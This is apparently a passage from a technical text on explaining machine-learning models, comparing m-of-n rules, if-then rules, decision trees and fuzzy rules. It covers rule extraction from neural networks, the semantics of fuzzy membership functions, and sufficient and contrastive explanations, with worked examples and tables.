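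Towell and Shavlik used the problem to test whether extraction could recover rules they already knew. They damaged the correct rules in 15 ways, for example by deleting a condition or changing "exactly two" to "exactly three". They then built a network from each damaged version, trained it on larger and larger samples of robots, and extracted rules with MofN and with SUBSET, which looks for ordinary if-then rules.

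In seven of the 15 cases, the network couldn't learn its training examples. Replacing one correct condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. Whenever MofN learned the concept, it extracted the correct rules. Across the first two MONK's problems, MofN needed fewer examples than the network in all cases but one, because it removed weak links that made the network misclassify unseen robots. SUBSET usually needed more examples than either MofN or the network.

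The test favours MofN because every network started from rules already in m-of-n form. A network with random starting weights could also learn the concept reliably when trained on 47% of the robots, but the extraction tests did not include such networks. The experiment therefore shows that MofN can recover a count from a network built to contain one, but not whether it could find the same count in an ordinary network.

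### Separate pairs and parity

If-then rules do best when a model has several unrelated reasons for the same answer. If a model answers "yes" when both conditions hold in at least one of k separate pairs, describing it takes k if-then rules with two conditions each. M-of-n rules can't reduce that number, because a rule that counts conditions across two pairs can't distinguish one complete pair from one condition in each.

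Because of the replication problem, the tree for this concept grows exponentially with the number of pairs. In the clinic's referral policy, which had two pairs of symptoms, the four patients with one symptom from each pair needed separate leaves. With k pairs there are 2ᵏ such inputs, and each needs its own leaf for the same reason. A policy with ten pairs therefore takes ten rules, or a tree with more than 1,024 leaves.

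The rule set is short only because it leaves the "no" class to the default. By the same argument, explicit rules for "no" would also number 2ᵏ. Cooper and colleagues give a more extreme case in which k rules have k conditions each and share none. The opposite class then takes kᵏ rules, or 3,125 when k is five. They also prove that if rules with at most k conditions can describe both classes, neither class needs more than kᵏ rules, however many features there are.

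Parity is hard for every format in the table. The answer is "yes" when an odd number of the n conditions hold, so changing any one condition always changes the answer. Each if-then rule must therefore test all n conditions and covers only one combination. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations get "yes", so the rule set needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules, and the tree needs a leaf for every combination. A correct m-of-n rule also has to require all n conditions, as in the robot problem, so a plain set of m-of-n rules is no shorter than a set of if-then rules.

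If "and not" is allowed, parity over ten conditions can be written as "at least 1 and not at least 2, or at least 3 and not at least 4", and so on, which takes ten clauses instead of 512 rules. A tree with m-of-n tests can apply the same ten tests in order. TREPAN could not produce this tree, or the two-test tree for "exactly two of six", because it never uses a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path.

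### Counting leaves, rules or conditions

Trees look worse in the table than they are, because a tree describes both classes and the if-then column covers only one. Adding rules for "no" would take n more rules for the conjunction, 126 for "at least 5 of 9", 26 for "exactly 2 of 6" and 2ⁿ⁻¹ for parity. In all four cases, the total equals the number of leaves. The exception is the separate pairs, where a tree that deals with one pair at a time has 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 leaves, compared with 2ᵏ + k rules for both classes. For some other functions, the smallest tree grows faster than any fixed power of the combined size of the two rule sets.

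The unit of measurement matters as well. Audemard and colleagues measure a rule set by its total number of conditions and a tree by its number of nodes, meaning tests and leaves together. On that basis, the tree is smaller than the one-class rule set for three of the concepts:

| Concept | Conditions in the if-then rules | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 9 | 630 | 503 |
| Exactly 2 of 6 | 90 | 81 |
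| An odd number of 10 | 5,120 | 2,047 |
| At least one of 10 separate pairs | 20 | more than 2,000 |

The paths in a tree share the tests near the root, while every rule must repeat its conditions in full. A claim that one format is more compact than another therefore needs a stated unit of size.

No format is the shortest for every concept. For a majority, a single m-of-n rule is far shorter than the alternatives. For separate pairs, if-then rules are as short as m-of-n rules and much shorter than a tree. For parity, an ordinary tree is smaller than a plain set of either kind of rule. A concept never needs more m-of-n rules than if-then rules, but m-of-n rules save space only where some conditions are interchangeable in the model.

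### What a size limit does to an explanation

A list of 126 rules is too long to read, so in practice the user sets a limit and the algorithm looks for the best approximation within it. If the format suits the model, the resulting rules are correct but incomplete. Suppose the limit for the ten separate pairs is eight rules. The algorithm has to leave out two pairs, but the other eight rules are still correct, so the reader learns eight of the ten reasons for a "yes" and is misled only if they assume the list is complete. If all inputs are equally common, fidelity is 95.6%.

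A format that doesn't suit the model can mislead the reader about how the model works. Suppose the model is "at least 5 of 9", with conditions A to I, and the limit is a tree with five tests. An algorithm could return this tree:

```
A?
├─ yes → B?
│        ├─ yes → YES
│        └─ no  → C?
│                 ├─ yes → YES
│                 └─ no  → NO
└─ no  → D?
         ├─ yes → E?
         │        ├─ yes → YES
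         │        └─ no  → NO
         └─ no  → NO
```

The tree agrees with the model on 366 of the 512 possible inputs, or 71.5%. The model treats the nine conditions identically, but a reader of the tree would naturally conclude that B and C matter only when A holds, that D and E matter only when it doesn't, and that F, G, H and I never matter. Replacing D with B and E with C gives a tree that has the same fidelity but implies different things about which conditions matter, so fidelity provides no reason to prefer either tree.

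Limiting the length of rules can be worse than limiting their number. In "exactly two of six", every correct rule for "yes" has six conditions. If the limit is four, an algorithm that accepts only correct rules finds none for "yes". It finds 20 rules for "no", one for each set of three true conditions, but misses the rules for robots with fewer than two true conditions, because those rules need five conditions each. With "yes" as the default, the explanation amounts to "at most two of six". Its fidelity is 89% if all 64 combinations are equally common, but only 73% on the 432 robots, where fewer of the conditions tend to hold. The reader would learn that the model rejects robots with three or more of the features, but not that it also rejects robots with fewer than two.

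For "at least 5 of 9", the same limit leaves no correct rules for either class. Towell and Shavlik object to such limits, including the one Saito and Nakano used, because a limit that suits one problem may not suit another and some problems need long rules. For one of their DNA problems, even the lowest safe limit could have meant checking more than 100,000 sets of conditions. Their own limit on the number of rules also causes distortions.

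The short set of SUBSET rules printed for the promoter problem is an example. To fit it on a page, the limits were set so low that its accuracy fell to 75%. Three of its rules each require a different pair of the same three intermediate conditions, so together they make a 2-of-3 rule. Another 12 approximate a 3-of-7 rule, which would take 35 rules to write out in full. A reader of these 12 rules sees a list of particular nucleotide patterns, with nothing to indicate that the network was roughly counting matches.

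Parity is the extreme case. If a path leaves any condition untested, exactly half of the combinations that reach its leaf have an odd number of true conditions. A tree for ten conditions that stops after nine tests on every path has 512 leaves and a fidelity of 50%, the same as a single leaf. When a learner chooses one test at a time, no test improves the tree until the last one on a path. On a finite sample, chance differences will make some earlier tests look useful, and the resulting tree will describe only the sample.

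Cooper and colleagues provide measurements for the second MONK's problem. They trained ordinary trees on the 169 examples with different limits on depth and tested them on all 432 robots:

| Maximum depth | Leaves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 56.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 63.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 61.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 68.3% |
| 6 | 40 | 78.9% |

The trees with a depth of four or less did worse than answering "no" for every robot. They still look like explanations because they name features and assign definite classes. Part of the error comes from the small sample of examples they learned from. A model that could classify any robot on request would supply enough examples to remove that part, but a tree limited to eight leaves still couldn't represent a concept that needs 41.

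High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the reader will see the pattern either. AQ17-HCI, another program in the comparison by Thrun and colleagues, reached 93.1% on this problem using only logical operators. It defined dozens of intermediate conditions in terms of one another, and nothing in the printed result suggests that the answer depends on a count.

A reader who has only one set of rules can't easily tell a real pattern from the effect of a size limit. Extracting rules again with a different random seed can help. If the features change while the fidelity stays the same, the choice between them was arbitrary. Extracting rules in another format of similar size can also help. For "at least 5 of 9", the tree with five tests has a fidelity of 71.5%, while one m-of-n rule with nine conditions reaches 100%.

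## What can fuzzy rules say that crisp rules cannot?

A few fuzzy rules can describe sloping and curved boundaries that box rules only approximate, because fuzzy conditions become true gradually instead of at a single cut-off. The membership function that defines each word, such as "high", determines how gradual this change is.

A common shape for this function is a trapezoid with four corners, a, b, c and d. The degree is 0 up to a, rises evenly to 1 at b, stays at 1 until c and falls evenly to 0 at d. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, divide one feature into three words in this way:

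- Low is 1 up to 1.12 and falls to 0 at 4.96.
- Medium rises from 0 at 1.12 to 1 at 3.04, stays there until 7.09 and falls to 0 at 9.23.
- High is 0 up to 4.96, rises to 1 at 9.23 and stays there.

The words "low" and "medium" overlap, so a value of 2 is low to degree (4.96 − 2)/(4.96 − 1.12) = 0.77 and medium to degree (2 − 1.12)/(3.04 − 1.12) = 0.46.

Many systems compute "and" as the minimum of the degrees, which is 0.6 for degrees of 0.7 and 0.6. Only the weakest condition counts, so raising the 0.7 to 0.9 would not change the result. Alternatives are to multiply the degrees, or to add the two degrees and subtract 1, replacing negative results with 0. All three definitions agree with the ordinary "and" when every degree is 0 or 1, so crisp rules are a special case of fuzzy rules.

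### Degrees and probabilities

If a temperature of 38.4 °C is "high" to degree 0.7, the 0.7 describes how well the reading fits a vague word. It is not a probability, which describes incomplete knowledge. Before a nurse takes the temperature, there may be a 70% chance that it is over 38 °C. The measurement turns that chance into 0% or 100%, but a known reading of 38.4 °C is still "high" to degree 0.7.

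Degrees also follow different arithmetic from probabilities. The degrees of "low" and "medium" for the value 2 add up to 1.23, whereas the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes can add up to at most 1. If "high" holds to degree 0.7 and "not high" to degree 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, taking the minimum for "and" gives "high and not high" a degree of 0.3, whereas the probability that a reading is both over 38 °C and not over 38 °C is zero.

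Some systems divide the total degree of the rules for one class by the total for all rules, which gives numbers that add up to 1. Duch, Setiono and Żurada, in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, use these numbers to estimate class probabilities, but caution that they are not "true probabilities" and only indicate how strongly the rules support each class. Someone who wants to treat 0.7 as a probability would have to check whether about 70% of the patients with that score have the disease.

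### When several rules hold in part

An input often satisfies several fuzzy rules to some degree, and those rules may predict different classes. This is normal in a fuzzy rule set, though it would be a conflict in a crisp one, and there are two usual ways to reach a decision.

The first is to follow the strongest rule, the one that holds to the highest degree. The second is to take a weighted average. If rule r holds to degree βᵣ and its conclusion is the number cᵣ, the output is

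(β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + …) / (β₁ + β₂ + …).

The two methods can disagree. Suppose one rule for "positive" holds to degree 0.5 and two rules for "negative" each hold to degree 0.3. Using the strongest rule gives "positive". With 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the weighted average is 0.5/1.1 = 0.45, which is below a cut-off of 0.5 and so gives "negative". So even if "and" is defined, a list of fuzzy rules doesn't determine a classifier until someone also specifies how to combine the rules.

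Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues prefer the strongest-rule method because a single rule accounts for each decision. They call such rules "sufficient", which is misleading because a fuzzy rule that holds to degree 0.6 decides the class only if no rule for another class holds to a higher degree. A reader therefore has to check the competing rules too, whereas a crisp rule in a DNF guarantees its class whenever it applies.

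### A diagonal boundary from two rules

Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1 and that a model answers "positive" when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. Correct box rules need 49 rules to bring the error down to 1%. Two fuzzy rules make no error at all. Let high(x) = x and low(x) = 1 − x, take the minimum for "and", and follow the strongest rule:

- If x₁ is high and x₂ is high, then positive.
- If x₁ is low and x₂ is low, then negative.

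The positive rule holds to degree min(x₁, x₂). The negative rule holds to degree min(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂), which equals 1 − max(x₁, x₂). The answer is therefore "positive" when

min(x₁, x₂) + max(x₁, x₂) > 1.

With two features, the smaller plus the larger is x₁ + x₂. At (0.9, 0.2), for example, the positive rule holds to degree 0.2 and the negative rule to degree 0.1, and x₁ + x₂ is 1.1, which is above 1. An oblique rule expresses the same boundary in one line, but the reader has to add numbers, whereas the fuzzy rules use only words.

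Two fuzzy rules can also match any curved boundary on which one feature is a function of the other. Kuncheva (2000) shows this in *How Good Are Fuzzy If-Then Classifiers?* by extending a lemma by Klawonn and Klement. Suppose the boundary is x₂ = f(x₁), with f between 0 and 1. As before, high(x₂) = x₂, but x₁ now fits the positive rule's word to degree 1 − f(x₁) and the opposite word to degree f(x₁). By the calculation above, the positive rule wins exactly when x₂ is greater than f(x₁).

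This explanation is very short only because the membership function contains the whole boundary. If f goes up and down ten times, so does the membership function that defines the "word" for x₁, and no ordinary word has such a meaning. Kuncheva points out that the designer also has to know the boundary before building the rules, so it might be simpler to use the boundary directly. The number of rules doesn't reflect this complexity, just as the number of nodes in a tree doesn't reflect the conditions inside an m-of-n test.

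Readable fuzzy rules can produce some curved boundaries. In another of Kuncheva's examples, one class clusters around the point (4, 2) and the other is spread evenly over a square. The best possible boundary is a circle of radius 2.15. Her rules assign the first class if x₁ is "about 4" and x₂ is "about 2", and the second for any values of x₁ and x₂. The membership functions for "about" are bell curves, and their product depends only on the distance from (4, 2), so the boundary is exactly a circle. Box rules could only approximate it with a stepped boundary.

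### Three features

The two rules for the diagonal extend to three features. The model now predicts "positive" when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is greater than 1.5, and the rules become "if all three are high, then positive" and "if all three are low, then negative".

At (0.2, 0.7, 0.7) the sum is 1.6, so the model classifies the input as positive. The positive rule holds to degree 0.2, but the negative rule holds to the higher degree min(0.8, 0.3, 0.3) = 0.3, so the rules incorrectly classify it as negative. Their result still depends only on whether the smallest and largest feature values add up to more than 1, and the middle value has no effect. If all inputs in the cube are equally common, the rules' fidelity to the model is 87.5%.

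Adding more rules of this kind can't remove the error entirely. Von Schmidt and Klawonn (1999), in *Fuzzy max-min classifiers decide locally on the basis of two attributes*, show that a classifier which uses the minimum and the strongest rule takes only two features into account in any small neighbourhood. The reason is fairly simple:

1. The minimum of several degrees is one of those degrees, so each rule's degree comes from a single feature.
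2. The strongest rule for a class therefore also gets its degree from a single feature.
3. Choosing between two classes means comparing one such degree with another, which involves at most two features.

The same two features usually still determine the answer after a small change to the input, although other pairs may determine it elsewhere. At (0.2, 0.6, 0.75), for example, x₂ could take any value from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing the answer. The model's boundary depends on all three features at every point, so no finite set of these rules can match it.

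The theorem needs a condition on the membership functions, because two functions could otherwise cross infinitely often near a point, so that the larger one keeps changing. Kuncheva reports that von Schmidt and Klawonn require each function to have a Taylor expansion on either side of every point, meaning that it can be written as a power series there. Most of the usual shapes satisfy this.

Klawonn and Klement suggested a different "and", such as the product. With high(x) = x and low(x) = 1 − x, the product gets (0.2, 0.7, 0.7) right but gives the wrong class at (0.02, 0.8, 0.8). It does match the boundary everywhere if the membership functions are exponential:

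high(x) = eˣ⁻¹ and low(x) = e⁻ˣ.

If S is the sum of the three features, the positive rule then holds to degree eˢ⁻³ and the negative rule to degree e⁻ˢ. The positive rule holds to the greater degree exactly when S is above 1.5. But the lowest possible value of a feature, 0, now counts as "high" to degree 0.37. The rules have perfect fidelity and the same wording as before, but a reader would misunderstand what "high" means.

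### From fuzzy rules to crisp ones

A fuzzy classifier still has to choose a class for each input, so crisp rules should be able to reproduce its decisions. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues give an algorithm that converts any strongest-rule classifier into crisp rules with exactly the same decision boundaries. The algorithm divides the inputs into regions according to which fuzzy rules hold to a degree above 0. Within each region, it writes one crisp rule for every fuzzy rule that could be the strongest there.

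One of their examples has three fuzzy rules: "if x₁ is low, then class 0", "if x₂ is high, then class 1" and "if x₁ is high, then class 2". The words for x₁ are the trapezoids given earlier, and x₂ starts to count as high at 1.19 and fully counts from 3.88. The conversion gives six crisp rules in four rectangular regions. In two of the regions only one fuzzy rule holds, so a box is enough. In the other two, the crisp rules have to compare degrees. Where x₁ is partly low and x₂ partly high, class 1 wins if

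(x₂ − 1.19)/2.69 > (4.96 − x₁)/3.84.

This is an oblique condition. At x₁ = 3, for example, x₂ has to exceed about 2.56. Crisp rules can therefore assign the same final classes as fuzzy rules, provided their conditions may compare sums or products of features. Fuzzy rules can add brevity, familiar words and a degree of support.

The conversion also shows that two rules can conflict. If x₁ is at most 1.12 and x₂ is at least 3.88, the rules for classes 0 and 1 both hold to degree 1. Because the degrees are equal, the classifier needs a tie-break, just as a crisp rule set would.

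N fuzzy rules give at most N × 2ᴺ⁻¹ crisp rules, which is 12 for three fuzzy rules and 5,120 for ten. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, and suggest using the actual number to compare the complexity of fuzzy classifiers. That would show some of the complexity that a short list of fuzzy rules hides.

### Approximating any boundary

Fuzzy systems are universal approximators. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error above zero, some fuzzy system with finitely many rules stays within that error everywhere in the region. Kuncheva sketches a proof for systems that use bell-shaped membership functions, multiply memberships to compute "and", and combine the rules' outputs by a weighted average. Adding or multiplying the outputs of two such systems gives the output of a third, and for any two different points, some system gives different outputs.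 By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a set of functions with these properties (and no point where all of them are zero) can approximate every continuous function on the region as closely as we like.

The theorem doesn't give the number of rules, but its proof suggests why that number can be large. Adding a weighted average over M rules to one over N rules produces an average over M × N rules, because every rule in one system combines with every rule in the other. Adding three systems of ten rules each would produce one with 1,000 rules.

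Kuncheva also proves that a fuzzy classifier with one rule for each stored example can be equivalent to the nearest-neighbour method, which gives an input the class of the most similar example. With 1,000 patients, the classifier has 1,000 rules of the form "if the patient is like patient 17, then patient 17's class". Each feature has 1,000 membership functions, whereas Kuncheva considers three or five words per feature comprehensible. The approximation theorem and the equivalence both use rules of this kind, so neither is evidence that a readable set of fuzzy rules can describe every model.

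The problem remains even with only a few words per feature if the designer writes a rule for every combination of them. With three words per feature, ten features need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules, and 20 features need about 3.5 billion. Kuncheva proves that such a complete grid also loses the advantage of being fuzzy. If the strongest rule determines the class, each rule applies wherever its words fit better than the alternatives on every feature. These regions are boxes, whatever the shape of the membership functions, so the classifier is a lookup table.

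The diagonal boundary in the example depends on leaving out the rules for "x₁ high, x₂ low" and "x₁ low, x₂ high". If we add them to complete the grid, the first holds to degree 0.8 at (0.9, 0.2) and overrides the original positive rule, which holds only to degree 0.2. The new rules override the original ones in this way throughout the two mixed quarters of the square. Whichever class each new rule assigns, it misclassifies half of its quarter, so the total error rises from zero to 25%.

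### Writing a network as fuzzy rules

If fuzzy systems and neural networks can both approximate any continuous function, it may be possible to translate one into the other. *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Amel, 2019) cites a 1993 proof that, under certain conditions, fuzzy systems are equivalent to radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance from a stored point. The equivalence is plausible because "close to the stored point" is already a fuzzy condition. The units in an ordinary feedforward network respond to a weighted sum, which has no obvious reading as a fuzzy condition.

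Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, offered an interpretation of these networks "so that they will no longer be seen as black boxes". They considered networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit turns its weighted sum u into a number between 0 and 1:

σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The difficulty is to split a unit that depends on all the inputs together into separate conditions on each one. Benítez and colleagues did this with a new operator for combining two degrees a and b:

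a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

The operator works because of how it treats odds. The odds of a degree a are a/(1 − a), and the odds of σ(u) are eᵘ. Combining a and b with the operator multiplies their odds. Adding u and v also multiplies the odds, since eᵘ⁺ᵛ = eᵘ × eᵛ. It follows that

σ(u + v) = σ(u) ∗ σ(v).

Suppose the first input contributes 1.5 to a unit's sum and the second contributes −0.5. Their degrees are σ(1.5) = 0.82 and σ(−0.5) = 0.38. Combining these degrees gives 0.73, which equals σ of the summed contributions, σ(1). Each hidden unit therefore becomes one fuzzy rule, with a condition for every input and the unit's output weight as its conclusion. Adding up the rules' contributions gives exactly the network's output.

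The operator combines two degrees of 0.8 to 0.94, which is higher than either, and two degrees of 0.3 to 0.16, which is lower than either, so it is neither an "and" nor an "or". A degree of 0.5 has no effect, and 0.8 and 0.2 cancel out to 0.5. The operator thus adds up evidence for and against a conclusion, and is the weighted sum in another notation. It also gives the share of support for "positive" when the rules "both high" and "both low" compete, with the product as "and", since those rules hold to degrees ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). A sigmoid unit is therefore equivalent to two competing rules, one requiring all its conditions to hold and the other requiring all of them to fail.

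Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, found an exact translation that avoids a special operator. Their "all-permutations" rule base has a rule for every combination of two opposite words. A small network shows how this can work. Suppose its output is 1 + 2 tanh(y₁) + 3 tanh(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the weighted sums that reach two hidden units, and tanh is a rescaled sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. The rules are:

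- If y₁ is positive and y₂ is positive, the output is 6.
- If y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative, the output is 0.
- If y₁ is negative and y₂ is positive, the output is 2.
- If y₁ is negative and y₂ is negative, the output is −4.

Let "positive" hold to degree σ(2y) and "negative" to degree 1 − σ(2y). If "and" multiplies these degrees, the weighted average of the four outputs is exactly the network's output. These rules are more natural to read than rules with the new operator, but each added hidden unit doubles their number, so 20 units would take 1,048,576 rules. Their conditions also refer to weighted sums, so the reader still has to know the weights.

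Kolman and Margaliot's book *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009) describes the equivalence as working in both directions, so a designer can also turn rules of this form into a network.

Holena considers a third route, using standard fuzzy logic. A single ReLU unit can calculate the "and" that adds two degrees and subtracts 1. Holena's algorithm replaces the network's curves with straight segments and then writes the result as a logical formula. The formula can approximate an ordinary network as closely as we like, but some steps of the algorithm have doubly exponential complexity. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) grows from 256 to more than four billion when n rises from 3 to 5. Holena concludes that the algorithm is impractical without simplification.

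An exact translation has 100% fidelity, but fidelity alone doesn't make it an explanation. The method of Benítez and colleagues turns a network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units into 50 rules with 100 conditions each. Each of the 5,000 conditions corresponds to one weight, so a reader who couldn't follow the weights still has at least as many numbers to deal with. The translation also doesn't show which conditions matter most or what a hidden unit responds to.

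Translating a neural network into fuzzy rules can still be a useful starting point. Someone can inspect one rule at a time, remove conditions that hardly change the degree to which it applies, and measure how much fidelity the simpler rules lose. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (Kolman and Margaliot, 2007) applies its equivalence between networks and fuzzy rules to a network that recognises digits on an LED display. Any gain in understanding has to come from simplifying the rules after the translation, which is possible only if the network is simple enough.

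### Do the words keep their meaning?

The main argument for fuzzy rules is that they use familiar words. A doctor is more likely to think "the temperature is high" than "the temperature is over 37.94 °C", and two patients on either side of a cut-off often need the same treatment. But a fuzzy rule can mislead readers if its membership functions don't match what its words normally mean.

Training can cause such a mismatch. In a neuro-fuzzy system such as ANFIS, gradient descent moves and stretches the membership functions to reduce the error. The error measure does not reward keeping "high" above "medium", or matching "high" to values that a person would call high. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) distinguishes structural interpretability, which concerns the number and length of the rules, from semantic interpretability,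 which concerns the meaning of the words. A system with only five short rules can still lack semantic interpretability if training has shifted its membership functions in this way.

Researchers measure whether two words remain distinct in several ways. One measure is the highest degree to which any value fits both words. For high(x) = x and low(x) = 1 − x, this is 0.5. For the exponential functions that matched the three-feature boundary, it is 0.61. Another measure, the Jaccard index, divides the area under both curves by the area under at least one of them. It rises from 0.33 for the straight lines to 0.61 for the exponentials. By both measures, the exponentials that gave perfect fidelity in that example made the words less distinct.

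Khaled and colleagues try to prevent this during training. Each round of their method, X-ANFIS, has three steps:

1. Calculate the best conclusions for the rules with the current membership functions.
2. Adjust the membership functions to reduce the prediction error.
3. Move the centres of neighbouring membership functions towards a chosen separation.

They report that the method consistently reached the target separation, with competitive accuracy, in about 5,000 training runs on nine data sets. But the tasks were to predict numbers, so the results don't directly show how well the method would work for classifiers.

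Membership functions can also be distinct without matching the usual meaning of their labels, as when a "low" temperature is centred on 39 °C and a "high" one on 41 °C. The distance that Khaled and colleagues use combines the difference between two functions' centres with the difference between their widths, so two functions with the same centre can count as distinct if one is much wider. Khaled and colleagues also describe an index, developed by Gacto and colleagues, that comes closer to measuring meaning. It compares each tuned function with its original position and shape, but it assumes that the original was right.

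Readers can misunderstand a word like "high" even when its membership function has not been tuned. Some systems define "high" from the training data, so that it starts to apply at the 40th percentile and applies fully at the 60th. In a data set of healthy young adults, an ordinary blood pressure could then count as fully "high". To interpret the rules correctly, a reader has to see the membership functions, or at least a few example values.

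In a 2005 abstract in the digital mathematics library EuDML, Bodenhofer and Bauer wrote that interpretability was widely considered crucial for fuzzy rules, but nobody had investigated in formal detail what it meant. Most researchers relied on rough assumptions about the shape and overlap of membership functions.

According to Kuncheva, a fuzzy classifier with few rules usually needs irregular membership functions to be accurate, while one with simply shaped functions may need a great many rules. She thinks fuzzy classifiers are hardly the best choice when interpretability doesn't matter, because they tend to take more time and resources to reach the same accuracy as other models. She sees a case for them when a user will accept lower accuracy in exchange for a system they fully understand. Duch and colleagues suggest that handling sloping patterns may matter more than having soft boundaries,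 although they warn that combinations of features are hard to interpret.

### Fuzzy trees

*A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes an algorithm that keeps the meanings of words from drifting by fixing them before it builds any rules. The algorithm divides each numerical feature into "low", "medium" and "high" by the percentiles of the training data. It then grows a tree by adding one condition at a time, such as "age is high", choosing the condition that best separates the classes.

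A fuzzy version of Gini impurity measures how well the classes are separated. It is 0 when a branch contains a single class, and each example counts by the degree to which it belongs to the branch. Suppose a branch contains two ill patients with degrees 0.9 and 0.6, and a healthy patient with degree 0.5. The ill patients make up 1.5 of the total of 2, or 75%, so the impurity is 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375.

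The main logical advantage of a crisp tree is that a single path explains each decision. A fuzzy tree loses this advantage because a patient who is medium to degree 0.6 and high to degree 0.4 partly follows both branches. The tree may also lack a branch for some words, and when no leaf fits an input well, the algorithm can use an earlier node instead.

Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues compared their tree with three crisp methods and two other fuzzy ones on ten data sets. They also tested a version that adjusts the words to separate the classes better while keeping them in order. The averages were:

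| Method | Accuracy | Rules | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree | 76.92% | 10.40 | 23.71 |
| Fuzzy tree, adjusted words | 79.67% | not given | not given |
| FRR (fuzzy rules, gradient descent) | 81.11% | 13.77 | 26.71 |
| FGA (fuzzy rules, genetic algorithm) | 76.91% | 7.12 | 15.87 |
| CART (crisp tree) | 81.77% | 39.75 | 228.56 |
| C4.5 (crisp tree) | 83.57% | 131.92 | 1,068.55 |
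| RIPPER (crisp rule list) | 76.93% | 16.04 | 31.43 |

The fuzzy tree has about a quarter as many rules as CART and is 4.85 percentage points less accurate. But the fuzzy tree had a strict size limit, whereas the researchers pruned CART only lightly and let C4.5 grow to a depth of ten, so this doesn't show that fuzzy conditions make trees smaller. RIPPER is a fairer comparison because its rule lists are also short. It used crisp conditions and matched the fuzzy tree's accuracy with about eight more conditions. FRR had the best result for fuzzy rules, coming within a percentage point of CART's accuracy with about an eighth as many conditions. But FRR also learns differently, so the format may not be the reason.

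Some of the individual results are weaker than the averages suggest. On the Pima diabetes data, the fuzzy tree scored 65.10% with either set of words, the same as answering "no" for all 768 patients, 500 of whom don't have diabetes. On the South African heart disease data it scored 65.37%, also the share of the larger class. It seems more likely that the tree gave nearly everyone the same answer than that the original words already suited the data, which is how Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues interpret the unchanged scores.

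Most of the average gain from adjusting the words comes from one artificial data set, Ring, where accuracy rose from 59.86% to 83.70%. C4.5's printed scores average 85.57%, not the stated 83.57%, probably because its heart disease score is misprinted.

All these methods learned from the true classes, so the comparison measures accuracy, not fidelity to a trained model. The condition counts also leave out the membership functions. A crisp condition such as "age over 45" contains one number, while "age is high" refers to a trapezoid defined by up to four. A reader needs all of them to apply the rule exactly.

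## Which questions about a single decision can each format answer?

A single decision can be explained in two ways. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the input that is enough to produce the decision. A contrastive explanation is a set of facts about the input that can reverse the decision if they change. A refused loan applicant might want a sufficient reason so they can check the decision, and a contrastive explanation so they can get a different one next time.

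Let v be the input and S a set of features. The exact definitions are:

- S is a sufficient reason if every input with the same values as v on the features in S gets the same class as v, and no smaller set within S has this property.
- S is a contrastive explanation if some input with the same values as v on all the features outside S gets a different class, and no smaller set within S has this property.

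The hollyhock classifier accepts a plant if it has deciduous foliage and also has either heart-shaped leaves or both large flowers and a light green stem. For a plant with all four features, the foliage and leaves are one sufficient reason for acceptance, and the foliage, flowers and stem are another. The decision has three contrastive explanations, because the classifier would reject the plant if its foliage changed, if its leaves and flowers changed, or if its leaves and stem changed.

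Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, we could reverse the decision by changing the features in the contrastive explanation while leaving the sufficient reason intact, but an intact sufficient reason guarantees the decision. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so each kind of explanation determines the other.

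### Counting in an m-of-n rule

For a single m-of-n rule whose conditions test separate features, the sufficient reasons for a decision and the changes that would reverse it both come from counting true conditions. Suppose t of the n conditions are true and t is at least m, so the rule applies. Any m of the true conditions are enough for the decision, which gives C(t, m) sufficient reasons of size m. To reverse the decision, t − m + 1 of the true conditions must become false, leaving m − 1.

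A 3-of-5 rule with conditions A to E is satisfied when all except E hold. The sufficient reasons for that decision are ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Changing any one condition leaves at least three that hold, so the decision stays the same, but changing any of the six pairs from A, B, C and D reverses it.

When the rule doesn't apply, the same calculation works with the false conditions. Any n − m + 1 of them are enough for the negative decision, and making m − t of them true reverses it. For the 3-of-5 rule, the results are:

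| Conditions that hold | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | 10 of size 3 | 10 of size 3 |
| 4 | yes | 4 of size 3 | 6 of size 2 |
| 3 | yes | 1 of size 3 | 3 of size 1 |
| 2 | no | 1 of size 3 | 3 of size 1 |
| 1 | no | 4 of size 3 | 6 of size 2 |
| 0 | no | 10 of size 3 | 10 of size 3 |

A single decision can have a very large number of explanations. If all 20 conditions of a 10-of-20 rule hold, the decision has 184,756 sufficient reasons. Nobody needs to list them, because the rule describes them all in one line.

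The formulas fail when two conditions test the same feature. Under the rule "at least 2 of (age over 40, age over 60, smoker)", a smoker aged 65 meets all three conditions. The formula gives three sufficient reasons with two conditions each, but age alone is sufficient because it meets two conditions. Age alone is also a contrastive explanation, since a smoker aged 35 would meet only one condition.

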